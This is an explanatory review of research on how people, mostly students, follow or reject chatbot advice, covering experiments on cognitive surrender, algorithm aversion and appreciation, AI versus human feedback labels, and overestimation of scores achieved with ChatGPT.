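In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) used seven puzzles adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which a wrong answer comes quickly to mind. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs ten cents. But then the bat would cost $1.10 and the two together $1.20, so the ball must cost five cents. Checking the tempting answer takes a few seconds and no special knowledge.

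Shaw and Nave ran three experiments with 1,372 participants in total, including a small online repeat of the first. They recruited participants through a university's behavioural laboratory and Prolific. Some were probably students, but the findings are about adults in general.

A chatbot running on GPT-4o appeared alongside the puzzles. Hidden instructions made it randomly give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short explanation. Participants could consult it as much as they liked or ignore it, and they typed in their own final answers.

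In Study 1, 238 people could use the chatbot and 121 worked alone. Those with the chatbot consulted it on just over half the puzzles. When they did, they followed its right answers 92.7% of the time and its wrong answers 79.8% of the time. People working alone got 45.8% of the puzzles right. Across all puzzles, including those on which they never opened the chatbot, people who had it got 71.0% right when it was set to give right answers and 31.5% right when it was set to give wrong ones.

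The 79.8% overstates how often the chatbot misled people, because its wrong answer was the one people tend to think of anyway. Shaw and Nave did not record a first answer, so the effect of the advice can only be estimated. If people who left the chatbot closed did as well as people without one, those who consulted it and got a wrong answer were right roughly 19% of the time. They might have been right 46% of the time on their own. By this estimate, the wrong advice led to about 27 fewer right answers per 100 puzzles, and most of the others who followed it would have been wrong anyway.

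About half of the chatbot's advice was wrong, but people who had it did slightly better than people working alone, getting about 51% of answers right. Their confidence rose more than their accuracy, averaging 77.0 out of 100, compared with 65.3 for people working alone. Confidence was not significantly lower among people who happened to get more wrong advice.

### Thirty seconds per puzzle

Study 2 had 485 participants, and about half of them had only 30 seconds for each puzzle. Everyone could use the chatbot on every puzzle except one, placed at random, which measured how well they did alone.

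The 30-second limit made people worse at the puzzles. On the puzzle without the chatbot, accuracy was 46.9% with unlimited time and 32.6% with the limit. On the puzzles with the chatbot, it was 51.9% with unlimited time and 38.9% with the limit. People under time pressure did not consult the chatbot more often (49.9% of the time, against 53.9% for people with unlimited time).

The table shows how selectively people followed the chatbot in all three studies. It includes only puzzles on which they consulted the chatbot, and the values of *d*′ (discrimination) and *c* (response bias) are rough calculations from the averages.

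| | Followed right advice | Followed wrong advice | *d*′ | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1 | 92.7% | 79.8% | 0.62 | −1.14 |
| Study 2, no time limit | 80.3% | 74.6% | 0.19 | −0.76 |
| Study 2, 30 seconds | 67.4% | 72.3% | −0.14 | −0.52 |
| Study 3, no payment or feedback | 87.6% | 80.0% | 0.31 | −1.00 |
| Study 3, payment and feedback | 92.2% | 57.7% | 1.22 | −0.81 |

In Study 2, people with 30 seconds followed wrong advice slightly more often than right advice. But the difference in selectivity between them and people with more time was not statistically significant (p = 0.10), so the study is not reliable evidence that hurrying makes people less selective.

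When Shaw and Nave pooled all their experiments, time pressure did seem to matter (p = 0.044), but they were making a slightly different comparison. They took the puzzles on which people had consulted the chatbot and received a wrong answer, and compared following that answer with rejecting it *and* solving the puzzle. People rejected wrong answers almost as often under time pressure (about 20%) as without it (roughly 24%), but fewer than a third of their rejections under time pressure led to a right answer, compared with about three quarters without it. Some of those failures may simply be due to people running out of time, because Shaw and Nave marked unanswered puzzles as wrong.

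This suggests that a student in a hurry may be about as likely to sense that 51 metres is wrong as she would be with plenty of time, but may not have time to work out the correct answer, 48.

Some people also had good reason to use the chatbot when they were short of time, because even though it was wrong half the time, using it may have been better than working without it. Under the 30-second limit, people who consulted it at least twice had an accuracy of 71.3% when the chatbot was right and 12.1% when it was wrong, or about 42% on average. Those who consulted it once or never had an accuracy of 34.0%. People chose how often to consult it, however, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

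### Payment and feedback

Study 3 raised the stakes for some of its 450 Prolific participants. They earned 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each right answer, and learned after each puzzle whether they had got it right. The control group got neither the bonus nor the feedback.

Payment and feedback more than doubled how often people rejected wrong advice, from 20.0% to 42.3%. People also followed right advice slightly more often, so they had not simply become more suspicious of everything. Their *d*′, which measures how well they told right advice from wrong, was about 1.2, compared with 0.3 for the control group. This is a large improvement, and it is rare for both rates to improve together.

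Some of it came from working harder on the puzzles themselves:

| | Right without the chatbot | Right when it was right | Right when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No payment or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% |
| Payment and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% |

The first column comes from a single puzzle per person, but the difference is large. People who got payment and feedback were much better at the puzzles even without the chatbot, and someone who has worked out that the ball costs five cents can easily reject an answer of ten cents. Their better performance without it suggests that many people in the control group could have solved more puzzles than they did.

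Wrong advice still hurt the group that received payment and feedback. Its accuracy was 19 points lower when the chatbot was wrong than when people worked alone, compared with a 12-point drop in the control group. The drop was larger partly because this group got more answers right when working alone.

Study 3 cannot show whether the money or the feedback made the difference, because everyone who got one also got the other. The money could have made people try harder, or the feedback could have taught them that the chatbot was sometimes wrong or that the obvious answers to these puzzles usually were. The difference matters to teachers, because marking each answer immediately is a different job from making homework count for more. In a study by Marcoccia and colleagues, paying people for right answers about films, without giving feedback, only slightly reduced how often they consulted the AI.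 Separating the two causes in Study 3 would have required two more groups, one with only payment and one with only feedback.

Participants in Study 3 rated their confidence after each answer. They were more confident when the chatbot was available (82.2) than when it wasn't (77.5), and no less confident when the chatbot was wrong than when it was right. Still, a rating ten points higher went with 22% higher odds of the answer being correct, so people had some sense of which answers were worth rechecking.

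### Trust, enjoyment of thinking and intelligence

After the puzzles, participants answered questions about their trust in AI and their *need for cognition*, which is how much a person enjoys effortful thinking. They also took a two-minute test of fluid intelligence, the ability to reason through unfamiliar problems. The results were not equally consistent:

| | Study 1 | Study 2 | All studies pooled |
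|---|---|---|---|
| Higher trust in AI | Consulted it more, followed wrong advice more | Consulted it more, followed its advice more | Followed wrong advice more |
| Higher need for cognition | Consulted it less, no clear effect on following wrong advice | No clear effect on either | Followed wrong advice less |
| Higher fluid intelligence | Followed wrong advice less, no clear effect on consulting | No clear effect on either | Followed wrong advice less |

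In the pooled column, the comparison is again with people who rejected the wrong advice and solved the puzzle.

Only the result for trust was consistent. In a separate comparison in Study 2, people who used the chatbot at least twice did have a lower need for cognition than those who hardly used it. But the published test has about 2,400 degrees of freedom for 485 participants, so it seems to have counted each person several times, which makes a small difference look more certain than it is.

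The pooled effects of need for cognition and intelligence are clearer, but they may reflect skill at the puzzles as much as willingness to check the chatbot's answers. The puzzles come from the Cognitive Reflection Test, which tests reasoning, so people who do well on an intelligence test will solve more of them and have a right answer to compare with the chatbot's wrong one.

The trust ratings have a different problem, because people gave them after using the chatbot. Following its advice without noticing anything wrong might well have increased their trust. To test whether trust makes people follow bad advice, a researcher would have to change how much participants trust the chatbot, for example by telling a randomly chosen half of them that it had done badly on similar puzzles.

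### Surrender or sensible delegation?

Shaw and Nave call what they observed cognitive surrender, and argue that it differs from cognitive offloading. Their theory extends a common distinction in psychology between fast, intuitive thinking (System 1) and slow, deliberate thinking (System 2) by adding System 3, the reasoning that AI does outside the brain. In offloading, a person keeps thinking and fits the AI's result into her own reasoning, while in surrender she barely thinks about the problem.

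In an interview with Wharton Executive Education (2026), Nave adds that a person who surrenders to an AI adopts its decision "without recognizing the transfer has occurred". If that is right, a student might sincerely report having thought through a problem when she had only read a solution.

Shaw and Nave also distinguish surrender from automation bias. They associate automation bias with particular errors of omission and commission, and treat surrender as a broader habit of dependence. The distinction is less clear in their data, because Skitka and Mosier would have called following a chatbot's wrong answer an error of commission.

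The experiments do not show how much thinking people did. When people consulted the chatbot and it was wrong, Shaw and Nave counted following its advice as surrender (73.2% of cases) and rejecting it and answering correctly as offloading (19.7%). In the remaining 7.1%, people rejected the advice but still got the puzzle wrong. This method counts someone as surrendering even if she studied the explanation carefully and found it convincing, and as offloading even if she ignored the advice and solved the puzzle herself. Copying a *right* answer without reading the explanation does not count as surrender, because the measure includes only cases where the chatbot was wrong.

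A better test would look at what people did before answering. For example, the researchers could ask them to explain the answer with the chatbot closed, or record whether they tried the puzzle first.

The main reply to the idea of surrender is that following a usually reliable source is reasonable. Marcoccia and colleagues acknowledge that following AI advice is usually rational, so it is hard to tell a loss of judgment from an efficient division of labour. Shaw and Nave agree that surrender "is not inherently irrational" and may be the best policy when the system is statistically better than the person.

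Their own figures support this reply. If the chatbot had been right 95% of the time and people had behaved as they did in Study 1, they would have got about 69% of the puzzles right, compared with 46% working alone and 95% if they had copied every answer. The serious mistake would have been not opening the chatbot on nearly half the puzzles.

Shaw and Nave suggest that Study 3 can help distinguish surrender from a simple belief that the AI is accurate. Feedback should weaken such a belief, yet people who received feedback still followed 57.7% of the wrong advice. But each person saw only about three wrong answers. Someone who already had years of good experience with ChatGPT had little reason to abandon it after two or three mistakes, so the result is consistent with both reasonable trust and surrender.

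Delegating a calculation to a reliable source makes sense, but this argument is weaker when the answer is easy to check. Adding $1.10 and ten cents takes less time than reading the chatbot's explanation, so the argument does not explain why someone would skip a five-second check when paid for right answers.

It is also weaker for students, who aim to learn as well as to get the answer. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026), a study of students' work on maths problems, found that generative AI reduced how much students retained. The researchers interpret this as surrender, and argue that calculators and search engines had no such effect because they left the reasoning to the student. The finding would also fit a simpler explanation, that students who spend less time on problems get less practice. On either explanation, a student who is right to trust an answer can still learn less by accepting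 it.

### What students report

The evidence on students' own dispositions comes almost entirely from surveys and interviews.

Choudhuri, Sanchez and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Less, Trusting More*, surveyed 299 STEM students at five North American universities between April and June 2025. The students rated their trust in generative AI, how routinely they used it for coursework, and three habits of mind: reflection (monitoring one's own understanding), the need to understand why something works, and critical thinking.

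Students who trusted AI more also used it more (a standardised coefficient of 0.64). Students who used it more reported less reflection (−0.66), less critical thinking (−0.41) and less need for understanding (−0.21). The coefficient for reflection, which is strong for a survey, means that students one standard deviation higher in AI use were, on average, about two thirds of a standard deviation lower in reflection.

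Students who enjoyed technology, were comfortable with risk and felt confident with computers used AI more, and the model linked these traits to weaker habits of mind through that greater use. The pattern was much the same for students early and late in their degrees, and for those with more and less experience of AI, which is some reason to doubt that the problem goes away with time or experience.

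The exact figures may be unreliable, because a few of the published confidence intervals do not contain their own estimates. For example, the estimated link from trust through use to reflection is −0.39, but its interval runs from −0.54 to −0.45.

Choudhuri and colleagues describe trust in AI and its use as "affecting" students' habits, but they acknowledge that a one-time survey can only find associations. The results would look the same if students who already disliked reflecting used AI more. Heavy coursework could also produce the pattern by driving students to AI and leaving them less time to reflect. The survey did not test whether heavy users accept more wrong answers.

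Héctor Galindo-Domínguez and his colleagues studied self-regulation, the ability to organise oneself, make an effort and reflect, in 404 education students at the University of the Basque Country, whose average age was 20. They found that students who persevered and learned from their mistakes were less likely to rely on AI uncritically, but those with clearer goals, which are also part of self-regulation, trusted its answers more (University of the Basque Country, *Self-regulation is key to lowering overconfidence in Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

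Galindo-Domínguez suggests that students with clear goals use AI to make faster progress. That is plausible, since a student who knows what she wants to finish has a good reason to accept an answer and move on. If so, the common study-skills advice to "set clear goals" may do little to get students to check answers. But the University of the Basque Country reports only the direction of these links, not their size. As before, cause and effect could also be reversed, since students who rely heavily on AI may get fewer chances to practise persevering.

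Students who know that chatbots make mistakes do not always check their answers. *In ChatGPT they trust* reports interviews with 20 university students in Hong Kong, most of whom used ChatGPT to lighten their workload. Some knew that it "hallucinates", or makes things up, but relied on it anyway. *Perceptions of ChatGPT and its utilization for academic purposes among university students* (Yeung, 2024), which seems to draw on the same project, reports individual interviews with 20 undergraduates from six Hong Kong universities. Dependence on the technology was a prominent theme.

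These students resemble the pilots who knew that one fire warning was not enough reason to shut down an engine but did so anyway. The interviews show that a student can know about hallucinations and still defer to the chatbot, but not how common this is or whether knowing made any difference. The same students might have relied on ChatGPT even more if they had not known. Some may also have judged, reasonably, that the time they saved was worth an occasional fabrication.

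Students may also fail to notice their own lapses. Valland and Urban surveyed 269 students, mainly in Austria, North Macedonia and Hungary, for *Generative AI Use Patterns and Metacognitive Outcomes in University Students*. In the preliminary results, students reported few errors of commission (an average of 1.90) and somewhat more errors of omission (2.39), and rated their metacognitive awareness fairly high (3.39). Valland and Urban consider the low figure for commission consistent with students still evaluating AI's answers critically, but it is equally consistent with students not knowing which of the answers they accepted were wrong.

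Experiments can provide stronger evidence, but usually not about the effects of disposition. Knowledge at Wharton's *When Does AI Assistance Undermine Learning* describes an experiment in which chess club members trained with an AI tutor, and reports that skill and motivation influenced how much they over-relied on it. The researchers could control how learners got help, but they could not assign people to be skilled or motivated, and motivated learners may differ from unmotivated ones in many other ways.

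Teachers already set the stakes, which are easier to change than students' dispositions. Choudhuri and colleagues argue that handing work to AI may be rational when courses reward efficiency and shallow thinking has few immediate consequences. They suggest letting students write code with AI and then making them debug and adapt it without AI in a supervised session. A student who had accepted faulty code would then have to fix it herself. The idea is sensible, but they did not test it in their survey.

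### Fatigue, anxiety, workload and deadlines

No published experiment seems to have varied how tired, anxious, overloaded or short of time students were and then measured how well they told a chatbot's right answers from its wrong ones. Teachers might expect students to check least under these conditions.

The closest studies leave large gaps. Shaw and Nave's 30-second limit put people under time pressure, but a student with an essay due at midnight may have hours left and must decide how to spend them. Skitka's undergraduates all did the same tracking task while monitoring their gauges, so the experiment did not show how a lighter workload would have affected them. Liu and colleagues likewise set time limits for everyone, so their study did not show the effect of working without a limit.

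The effect of anxiety is especially hard to predict. An anxious student might check everything, or might accept the chatbot's answer quickly to be rid of the problem. She might also trust her own answers less, and so give up right ones as well as wrong ones.

Fatigue and deadlines would be fairly easy to study. To test fatigue, a researcher could place the same seeded errors at the beginning of a two-hour session for half the students and at the end for the other half. To test deadlines, a teacher could randomly give students one evening or four days for the same chatbot-assisted homework, then swap the groups on the next assignment so that nobody is worse off.

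Either experiment should end by returning each student's wrong answers with the message "There is a mistake in this solution. Find it." A tired student who then finds the error had the knowledge but did not use it. If she still can't find it, more sleep or a later deadline probably would not have helped her much.

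## When students reject correct answers

A student can also go wrong by rejecting a correct chatbot answer. Deutsch and Oca's engineering students did this more often than they accepted wrong answers. Suppose the chatbot reads the cart's graph correctly this time and gives 48 metres. The physics student has already got 60 by multiplying 6 metres per second by 10 seconds, forgetting that the cart took 4 seconds to reach that speed. If she sticks with 60, she loses the mark and probably keeps the misunderstanding.

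### A quiz with ChatGPT

In *Do Students Rely on AI?*, Zheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) studied students at Johns Hopkins University in autumn 2023, when most were still new to ChatGPT. The students were taking introductory courses in mathematics, physics, chemistry, economics or public health, and had spent eight weeks solving problems in groups led by fellow students. In weeks 9 to 11, ChatGPT-4 replaced the student leaders for the first 30 minutes of a session, while the students took a quiz of about three questions. Of the 216 students assigned to ChatGPT, 182 used it on at least one question, producing 315 conversations, each between one student and ChatGPT about one question.

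Teaching assistants graded the final answers. Another model, GPT-4o, then judged whether ChatGPT's reply was factually right, whether it addressed what the student had asked, and whether the student had followed it. Combining these judgments with the grades gives twelve categories:

| ChatGPT's reply | Followed, answer right | Followed, answer wrong | Not followed, answer right | Not followed, answer wrong | Total |
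|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right and relevant | 65 | 66 | 35 | 46 | 212 |
| Right but irrelevant | 1 | 1 | 6 | 39 | 47 |
| Wrong | 17 | 13 | 9 | 17 | 56 |

In the 46 conversations in the top row (14.6% of the total), students ignored a correct, relevant reply and then answered wrongly. Zheng and colleagues call this "inappropriate self-reliance". Students followed a wrong reply to a wrong answer only 13 times. The researchers conclude that students did not over-rely on AI and were thinking critically.

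That conclusion does not follow from the counts, because ChatGPT was seldom wrong. Students had 212 chances to ignore a correct and relevant reply and only 56 to follow a wrong one. The two failure rates are almost equal. Students ignored the reply and failed in 21.7% of the 212 cases, and followed it and failed in 23.2% of the 56.

These rates still depend on the final grade. ChatGPT often supplied only a formula or a single step, so a student could ignore a right reply and solve the problem anyway, or follow a wrong one and recover. Regardless of grade, students followed 62% of the right and relevant replies and 54% of the wrong ones. There were so few wrong replies that chance could easily explain this gap. By this measure, students showed little ability to tell good replies from bad ones and no general tendency to reject replies.

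### Problems with the categories

The paper is inconsistent about its categories. A note under its table of results gives 46 cases in which students followed a right but irrelevant reply and failed, but the table gives 1. The table must be correct, because the categories add up to 315 only if the figure is 1. The paper also lists "unguided failure" among the attempts guided by AI, although it defines that category by students not following the reply.

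In one of the paper's examples, a student asked for the formula relating heat to entropy, and ChatGPT correctly replied that the change in entropy is heat divided by temperature. The student then answered 100/20 instead of 100/293, apparently because they used the formula without converting 20 degrees Celsius to 293 kelvins. The researchers label this "failed application", which means following right advice and still getting the answer wrong, but they explain it by saying that the student did *not* follow the advice. If the same case can be described both ways, the distinction between the 66 failed applications and the 46 ignored replies is unclear.

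GPT-4o had the same difficulty. According to its instructions, it is usually hard to tell whether a student followed ChatGPT without knowing what the student was thinking. In one example in the instructions, a student answered 617 after ChatGPT said −618.67, and GPT-4o was to count this as not following. Elsewhere the paper mentions a conversation in which ChatGPT gave both −617 and −618.67 for the same sum. If this is the same conversation, the student may have copied ChatGPT's other answer and lost the minus sign. GPT-4o agreed with human experts more than 85% of the time, on fewer than 30 test cases. An error rate of 15% would affect about 47 conversations for each judgment, as many as the whole category of ignored replies.

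The table also shows, oddly, that students who followed wrong replies got the quiz question right 17 times out of 30, a slightly higher share than those who followed right and relevant ones (65 out of 131). The numbers are small, but they suggest that the errors in "wrong" replies often didn't matter for the quiz.

The study also lacks students' initial answers, so it can't show how many students gave up a correct answer of their own or kept a wrong one. It also leaves out every question on which students never opened ChatGPT, though not opening it may be the most common way of ignoring good advice. Its most useful finding is probably that about half of the students who followed a correct and relevant reply still got the question wrong.

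### Algorithm aversion

Nearly half of the students who used ChatGPT (87 of 182) used it for only one question. Zheng and colleagues suggest that a bad first experience may have put some of them off. Older research on statistical forecasts makes this plausible.

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) gave that name to people's tendency to choose a human forecaster over a more accurate algorithm. The researchers ran five experiments with 2,367 people. In the first, 361 people at a university laboratory, mostly young adults, used business school applications to predict how each applicant had later ranked among their classmates. A statistical model also predicted the rankings. Before the paid part, one group saw how well the model had done on 15 applicants, another saw how well their own predictions had done, a third saw both and a fourth saw neither. Everyone then chose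 whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine their pay for ten more applicants.

People who had seen the model's results were less likely to choose it, although it forecast better than they did. In the group that saw both the model's results and their own, the model was off by an average of 23 percentile points in the practice round and the people by 27. Average confidence in the model was 2.5 to 2.6 out of 5 among people who had seen its results and 3.0 to 3.2 among those who hadn't. Seeing their own errors did not significantly reduce people's confidence in themselves.

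The pattern held when 1,446 online participants ranked US states by number of airline passengers, a task on which the model's errors were about half the size of theirs. It also held when 354 people chose between the model's forecasts and another person's. In three of the four experiments that tested this, people who had seen the model outperform the human still chose the model significantly less often than people who had not seen its results.

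Some loss of confidence was reasonable, because the researchers had described the model as sophisticated and people may have expected an average error smaller than 23 points. But people were wrong to switch to a less accurate forecaster.

A rough check of the quiz data shows no clear sign that students stopped using ChatGPT because of its errors. Among the 87 students who used it once, its reply was wrong in 17% to 23% of cases (the category names don't allow an exact figure), compared with 18% of all conversations. These students' final answers were wrong 67% of the time, compared with 54% in the other students' conversations. However, students may not have noticed ChatGPT's errors, and some may have wanted help with only one question.

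### Algorithm appreciation

*Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) found the opposite preference. In the first experiment, 202 adults guessed a man's weight from a photograph, received advice and guessed again. The advice was always 163 pounds, one pound below the true weight. Half the participants read that it came from an algorithm, and the other half read that it was the average of other people's guesses. Both descriptions were true, because averaging is a simple algorithm.

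Logg and colleagues measured how far people moved toward the advice:

weight on advice = (final guess − first guess) ÷ (advice − first guess)

Someone who first estimates 150 pounds, is advised 163 and changes the estimate to 156 has moved 6 of the 13 pounds toward the advice, or 46%. The average was 45% when the advice came from "an algorithm" and 30% when it came from people. Participants also moved further toward the algorithm's advice when 215 adults predicted the chart positions of songs (37% against 21%) and when 286 predicted how attractive one stranger would find another (38% against 26%). In a sample of 154 from a university's participant pools, 75% of those given a choice of adviser picked the algorithm over another participant. Logg and colleagues asked researchers who study judgment to predict the attraction results, and those researchers expected participants to rely less on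 the algorithm than on people.

People gave too little weight to advice, whether it came from an algorithm or from other people. According to Logg and colleagues, someone with a single adviser should usually move about halfway toward the advice, and further if the advice is an average from many people. So a student who rejects a correct answer from a chatbot might have rejected it from a classmate too. Researchers can't distinguish a dislike of AI from a reluctance to take advice unless they also test how students respond to a classmate's answer.

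### Reconciling the two

The two sets of experiments conflict less than their titles suggest. Logg's participants had not seen the algorithm make mistakes. Dietvorst's participants lost their preference for the model after seeing its results. Logg and colleagues point out that those of Dietvorst's participants who had not seen results chose the model more often than the human.

Logg and colleagues asked 403 adults to choose between an algorithm's estimate and a person's. Participants preferred the algorithm less strongly when the other estimate was their own than when it was someone else's. Experienced forecasters also relied on algorithmic advice less than ordinary adults did, which made them less accurate.

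A student using a chatbot meets two of the conditions for aversion, since she has seen it make mistakes and may have her own answer. But a chatbot also saves her effort. Dietvorst's participants had to make all ten forecasts even if they chose the model, so using it saved them no effort. They also had to choose once for all ten forecasts, whereas a student can accept or reject each answer separately. Aversion seems most likely when she has already done the problem, because the chatbot would then save her little effort.

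A small study fits this pattern. In *Trust and Cognitive Shifts*, Shodunke and Olayemi (2026) had 21 engineering undergraduates write answers to open-ended questions, such as whether people can truly grasp infinity. After seeing a reply from the AI tool they trusted most, the students revised their answers only twice in 45 opportunities. But most of the questions had no single right answer, and revising meant more writing, so it was reasonable to keep the first answer.

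### The same feedback under two labels

Several experiments have tested whether students react to the word "AI" itself. Most used feedback on students' work, and students can find feedback unhelpful even when it isn't wrong.

Students usually rate feedback lower once they learn that it came from AI. Nazaretsky, Mejia-Domenzain and colleagues (2025), in *Who Gives Feedback Matters*, found this among 472 students from a range of subjects and levels. In *GenAI or Teacher?*, 73 university students rated AI and teacher feedback similarly until they learned the source of each. They then rated the AI feedback lower and the teacher feedback higher.

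Conversation may reduce the difference between how students judge AI and human tutors. In *Can a Robot Really Care About Me?*, Vu, Shi and Hsu (2026) gave 27 computing students two tutoring sessions by text, one with a tutor presented as human and one with a tutor presented as an AI. The same person played both. Students felt equally competent after each session, and none of the other differences in their ratings was significant after correction for multiple tests. Many doubted that an AI could care about them, but they were no harder on its mistakes. When the "AI" accepted a wrong answer, one student attributed this to AI not remembering much. When the "human" rejected a right one, another said, "It's okay. We humans make mistakes."

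Vu and colleagues also describe earlier studies with conflicting results. In one, students trusted a feedback provider more when it was labelled AI, and in another they trusted the human more. In a 2009 experiment, students went on to perform about equally well whether they were told their essay feedback came from a computer or an instructor, although a follow-up found that some discounted the computer's praise as automatic.

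Morris and Maes (2026), in *Same Feedback, Different Source*, measured behaviour as well as opinion. They recruited 150 adults online and analysed results from 148, with an average age of 37. Participants learned to make pictures with code and received feedback from Claude Sonnet 4. Some were told that the feedback came from a human teaching assistant, and those who believed this worked for an average of 948 seconds per module, compared with 741 for people whose feedback was labelled as AI and had the same one-minute delay. They did not rate the feedback as significantly more helpful.

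But 23 of the 50 people given the human label did not believe it, and the main comparison excludes them. They spent less time than the people given the AI label and wrote simpler programs. By a rough calculation, the human label had almost no average effect on time across all 50 people. Since people were not assigned to believe or disbelieve the label, believers and disbelievers may also have differed in motivation.

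### What students say and what they use

Surveys suggest that many students distrust AI feedback. In a student survey reported by FE News' *AI or Teacher Feedback*, 90.5% called teacher feedback trustworthy and 60.1% said the same of AI feedback. Among students who did not use AI for feedback, 28.7% cited lack of trust as a reason. UTS Education Express' *GenAI vs teachers who do students trust for feedback* (2025) reports that students found teachers better at identifying what specifically needed work, but that AI feedback felt less personally risky.

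Students who trust a teacher more than a chatbot may still accept the chatbot's answers. A student working late at night may have no teacher to ask, so she is choosing between the chatbot and her own judgment. Trusting the teacher more can also be correct. In *Assessing student perceptions and use of instructor versus AI-generated feedback* (2024), students improved their programs more after an instructor's feedback than after AI feedback. They didn't know which they had received, so the label cannot explain the difference.

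In *AI, Expert or Peer?*, Jacobsen, Mertens and colleagues (2025) directly compared what students thought of feedback with how they used it. They gave 273 student teachers in Germany a badly written goal for a maths lesson and one of 30 feedback messages about it, written by experts, fellow students or ChatGPT. Participants guessed who had written the message, rated it and then revised the goal. They recognised ChatGPT's messages only 36% of the time, compared with the 33% expected by chance. Those who thought a ChatGPT message came from a fellow student rated it 1.2 points more useful on a ten-point scale than those who recognised it.

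Participants' revisions did not reflect these beliefs. They adopted 52% of ChatGPT's suggestions, 45% of the experts' and 42% of the fellow students', and only the quality of the message predicted how many they used. However, they had been instructed to carry out the suggestions and not their own ideas, so the experiment could easily have missed a reluctance to follow advice from an AI. Participants may also have guessed that a message came from an AI *because* they found it unhelpful.

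What students say about AI therefore poorly predicts whether they will use a right answer from it. The engineering students' reports were also unreliable, since some said the AI had little influence on them after they had revised an answer to match it. None of these label experiments gave students both right and wrong answers under each label, so they cannot show whether distrust of AI makes students reject right answers in particular.

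### Four reasons for rejecting a right answer

Suppose the chatbot correctly says 48 metres and explains that the distance is the area under the line. Four students hand in 60 anyway, each for a different reason:

- **Overconfidence.** The first multiplied 6 by 10, is almost certain of the result and assumes the chatbot has slipped.
- **Distrust of AI.** The second did the same and is not at all sure, but believes that chatbots can't read graphs.
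- **Failure to understand or apply the advice.** The third tries the chatbot's method, forgets to halve the triangle and gets 24 + 36 = 60. She decides that the chatbot must have added wrongly.
- **A wish to do the work herself.** The fourth closes the window before reading the solution, and then multiplies 6 by 10.

All four students have made a mistake if only the final answer counts, but if the aim is learning, the first student's error is the most serious because she has no reason to look at the problem again. Like the participants in He and colleagues' study who overestimated themselves, she would probably reject good advice from anyone.

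The second student's distrust does little harm if it makes her check the answer. She would learn more from tracing the graph than from copying 48. Her distrust becomes an error when she rejects the answer without checking it, just because an AI wrote it. A lesson that only warns her about chatbots' mistakes could make this worse, since such training can lead students to reject more correct answers too.

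The third student did what a teacher would want until the last step, where she misjudged the advice. Her real difficulty is with the area of a triangle, and telling her to trust the chatbot more would get her the mark without resolving that difficulty.

The fourth student has made no error of judgment. She chose practice over a quick answer, and practice is often why the teacher set the problem. Her choice becomes a mistake only if she never compares her answer of 60 with the solution, because then she is practising the wrong method. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, 2020) reports that people are more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts. Similarly, a student who refuses a finished solution might accept a hint that leaves her some of the work.

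A teacher can't tell these students apart from their answers, and a chat log would identify only some of them. A few short checks would do better:

| Reason | What the teacher does | What points to this reason |
|---|---|---|
| Overconfidence | Asks for an answer and a confidence rating before any advice | High confidence in wrong answers, and little movement toward right advice from any source |
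| Distrust of AI | Gives right solutions to similar problems, some from a chatbot and some from a person | The student follows the person's solutions more often |
| Failure to understand or apply | Says that the method is right and sets the same problem with new numbers | The student still can't carry it out |
| Wish to do the work herself | Offers a choice of no help, a hint or a full solution, and shows the solution afterwards | The student declines help, then corrects her own answer willingly |

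The check for distrust needs the most care, because a student who accepts the chatbot's solution when the teacher repeats it may be responding sensibly to a second opinion. It is better to use different problems of equal difficulty and to swap the sources for half the class. The source labels should also be true, because false ones are dishonest and students may see through them, as nearly half did in Morris and Maes's experiment. A teacher could write some of the solutions, have a chatbot write the others, and edit them all to a similar length and style.

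A student can have several of these reasons at once, and a single question won't separate them. The check for understanding is the best place to start because it takes only one extra problem, and because in the Johns Hopkins quizzes more students failed after following a correct, relevant reply than after ignoring one.

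## Judging afterwards what was learned

The physics student makes the last of her four judgments after finishing the homework, when she has to decide whether she could now solve a similar problem in an exam. Suppose she did ten problems with the chatbot and got nine right, but would have got only five right alone. If she takes the nine as a measure of her own ability, she will probably stop studying too early, as Nelson and Narens's students did.

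A student looking back on an evening's work with a chatbot could be judging any of three things: how many of her answers are right, which depends on her and the chatbot together; how many of the problems she could solve alone; or whether she would have learned more without the chatbot, which means comparing the evening with one that didn't happen. She can judge one of these well and another badly, so it matters which one researchers ask about.

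Her memory of the solution can also mislead her. According to *Your Students Don't Use LLMs Like You Wish They Did* (2026), the psychologists Bjork and Bjork showed that students confuse *retrieval strength*, how easily something comes to mind now, with *storage strength*, how well they have learned it. Just after reading the chatbot's solution, the student can recall every step and each one seems obvious, but in the exam she will have to produce the steps without it.

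A student who overrates her own ability will tend to study less. She may also skip checks because she expects to notice any mistake without them. It is harder to predict whether she will defer to the chatbot more or less. She may keep her own answers too often, like the overestimators in the experiment by He and colleagues. But if she credits the chatbot for her nine right answers, she may defer to it more next time.

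### Estimating a score achieved with ChatGPT

In *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser*, Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024) asked people to estimate the scores they had achieved with ChatGPT's help. The participants were US adults recruited through Prolific, with an average age of about 40 in the first study and 37 in the second. They worked on 20 logical reasoning problems from the Law School Admission Test, with ChatGPT-4o in a panel beside the questions, and had to send it at least one message per problem.

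Study 1 had no comparison group of its own, so the researchers compared its 246 participants with 3,543 people who had done the same problems without AI in an earlier study and averaged 9.45 correct answers. In Study 2, they recruited a comparison group that worked without AI and promised both groups a small bonus for estimating their scores accurately.

| | Study 1, with ChatGPT | Study 2, with ChatGPT | Study 2, without AI |
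|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 246 | 245 | 207 |
| Actual score out of 20 | 12.98 | 13.31 | 9.71 |
| Estimated score | 16.50 | 17.13 | 13.62 |
| Overestimate | 3.52 | 3.82 | 3.91 |
| AUC of confidence in each answer | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.61 |

People with ChatGPT scored higher than people without it, but slightly lower than ChatGPT alone (13.65). They overestimated their scores by almost four points, but in Study 2 the people without AI did the same. Confidence in individual answers distinguished right answers from wrong ones equally well in both groups, with an AUC only a little above chance (0.5).

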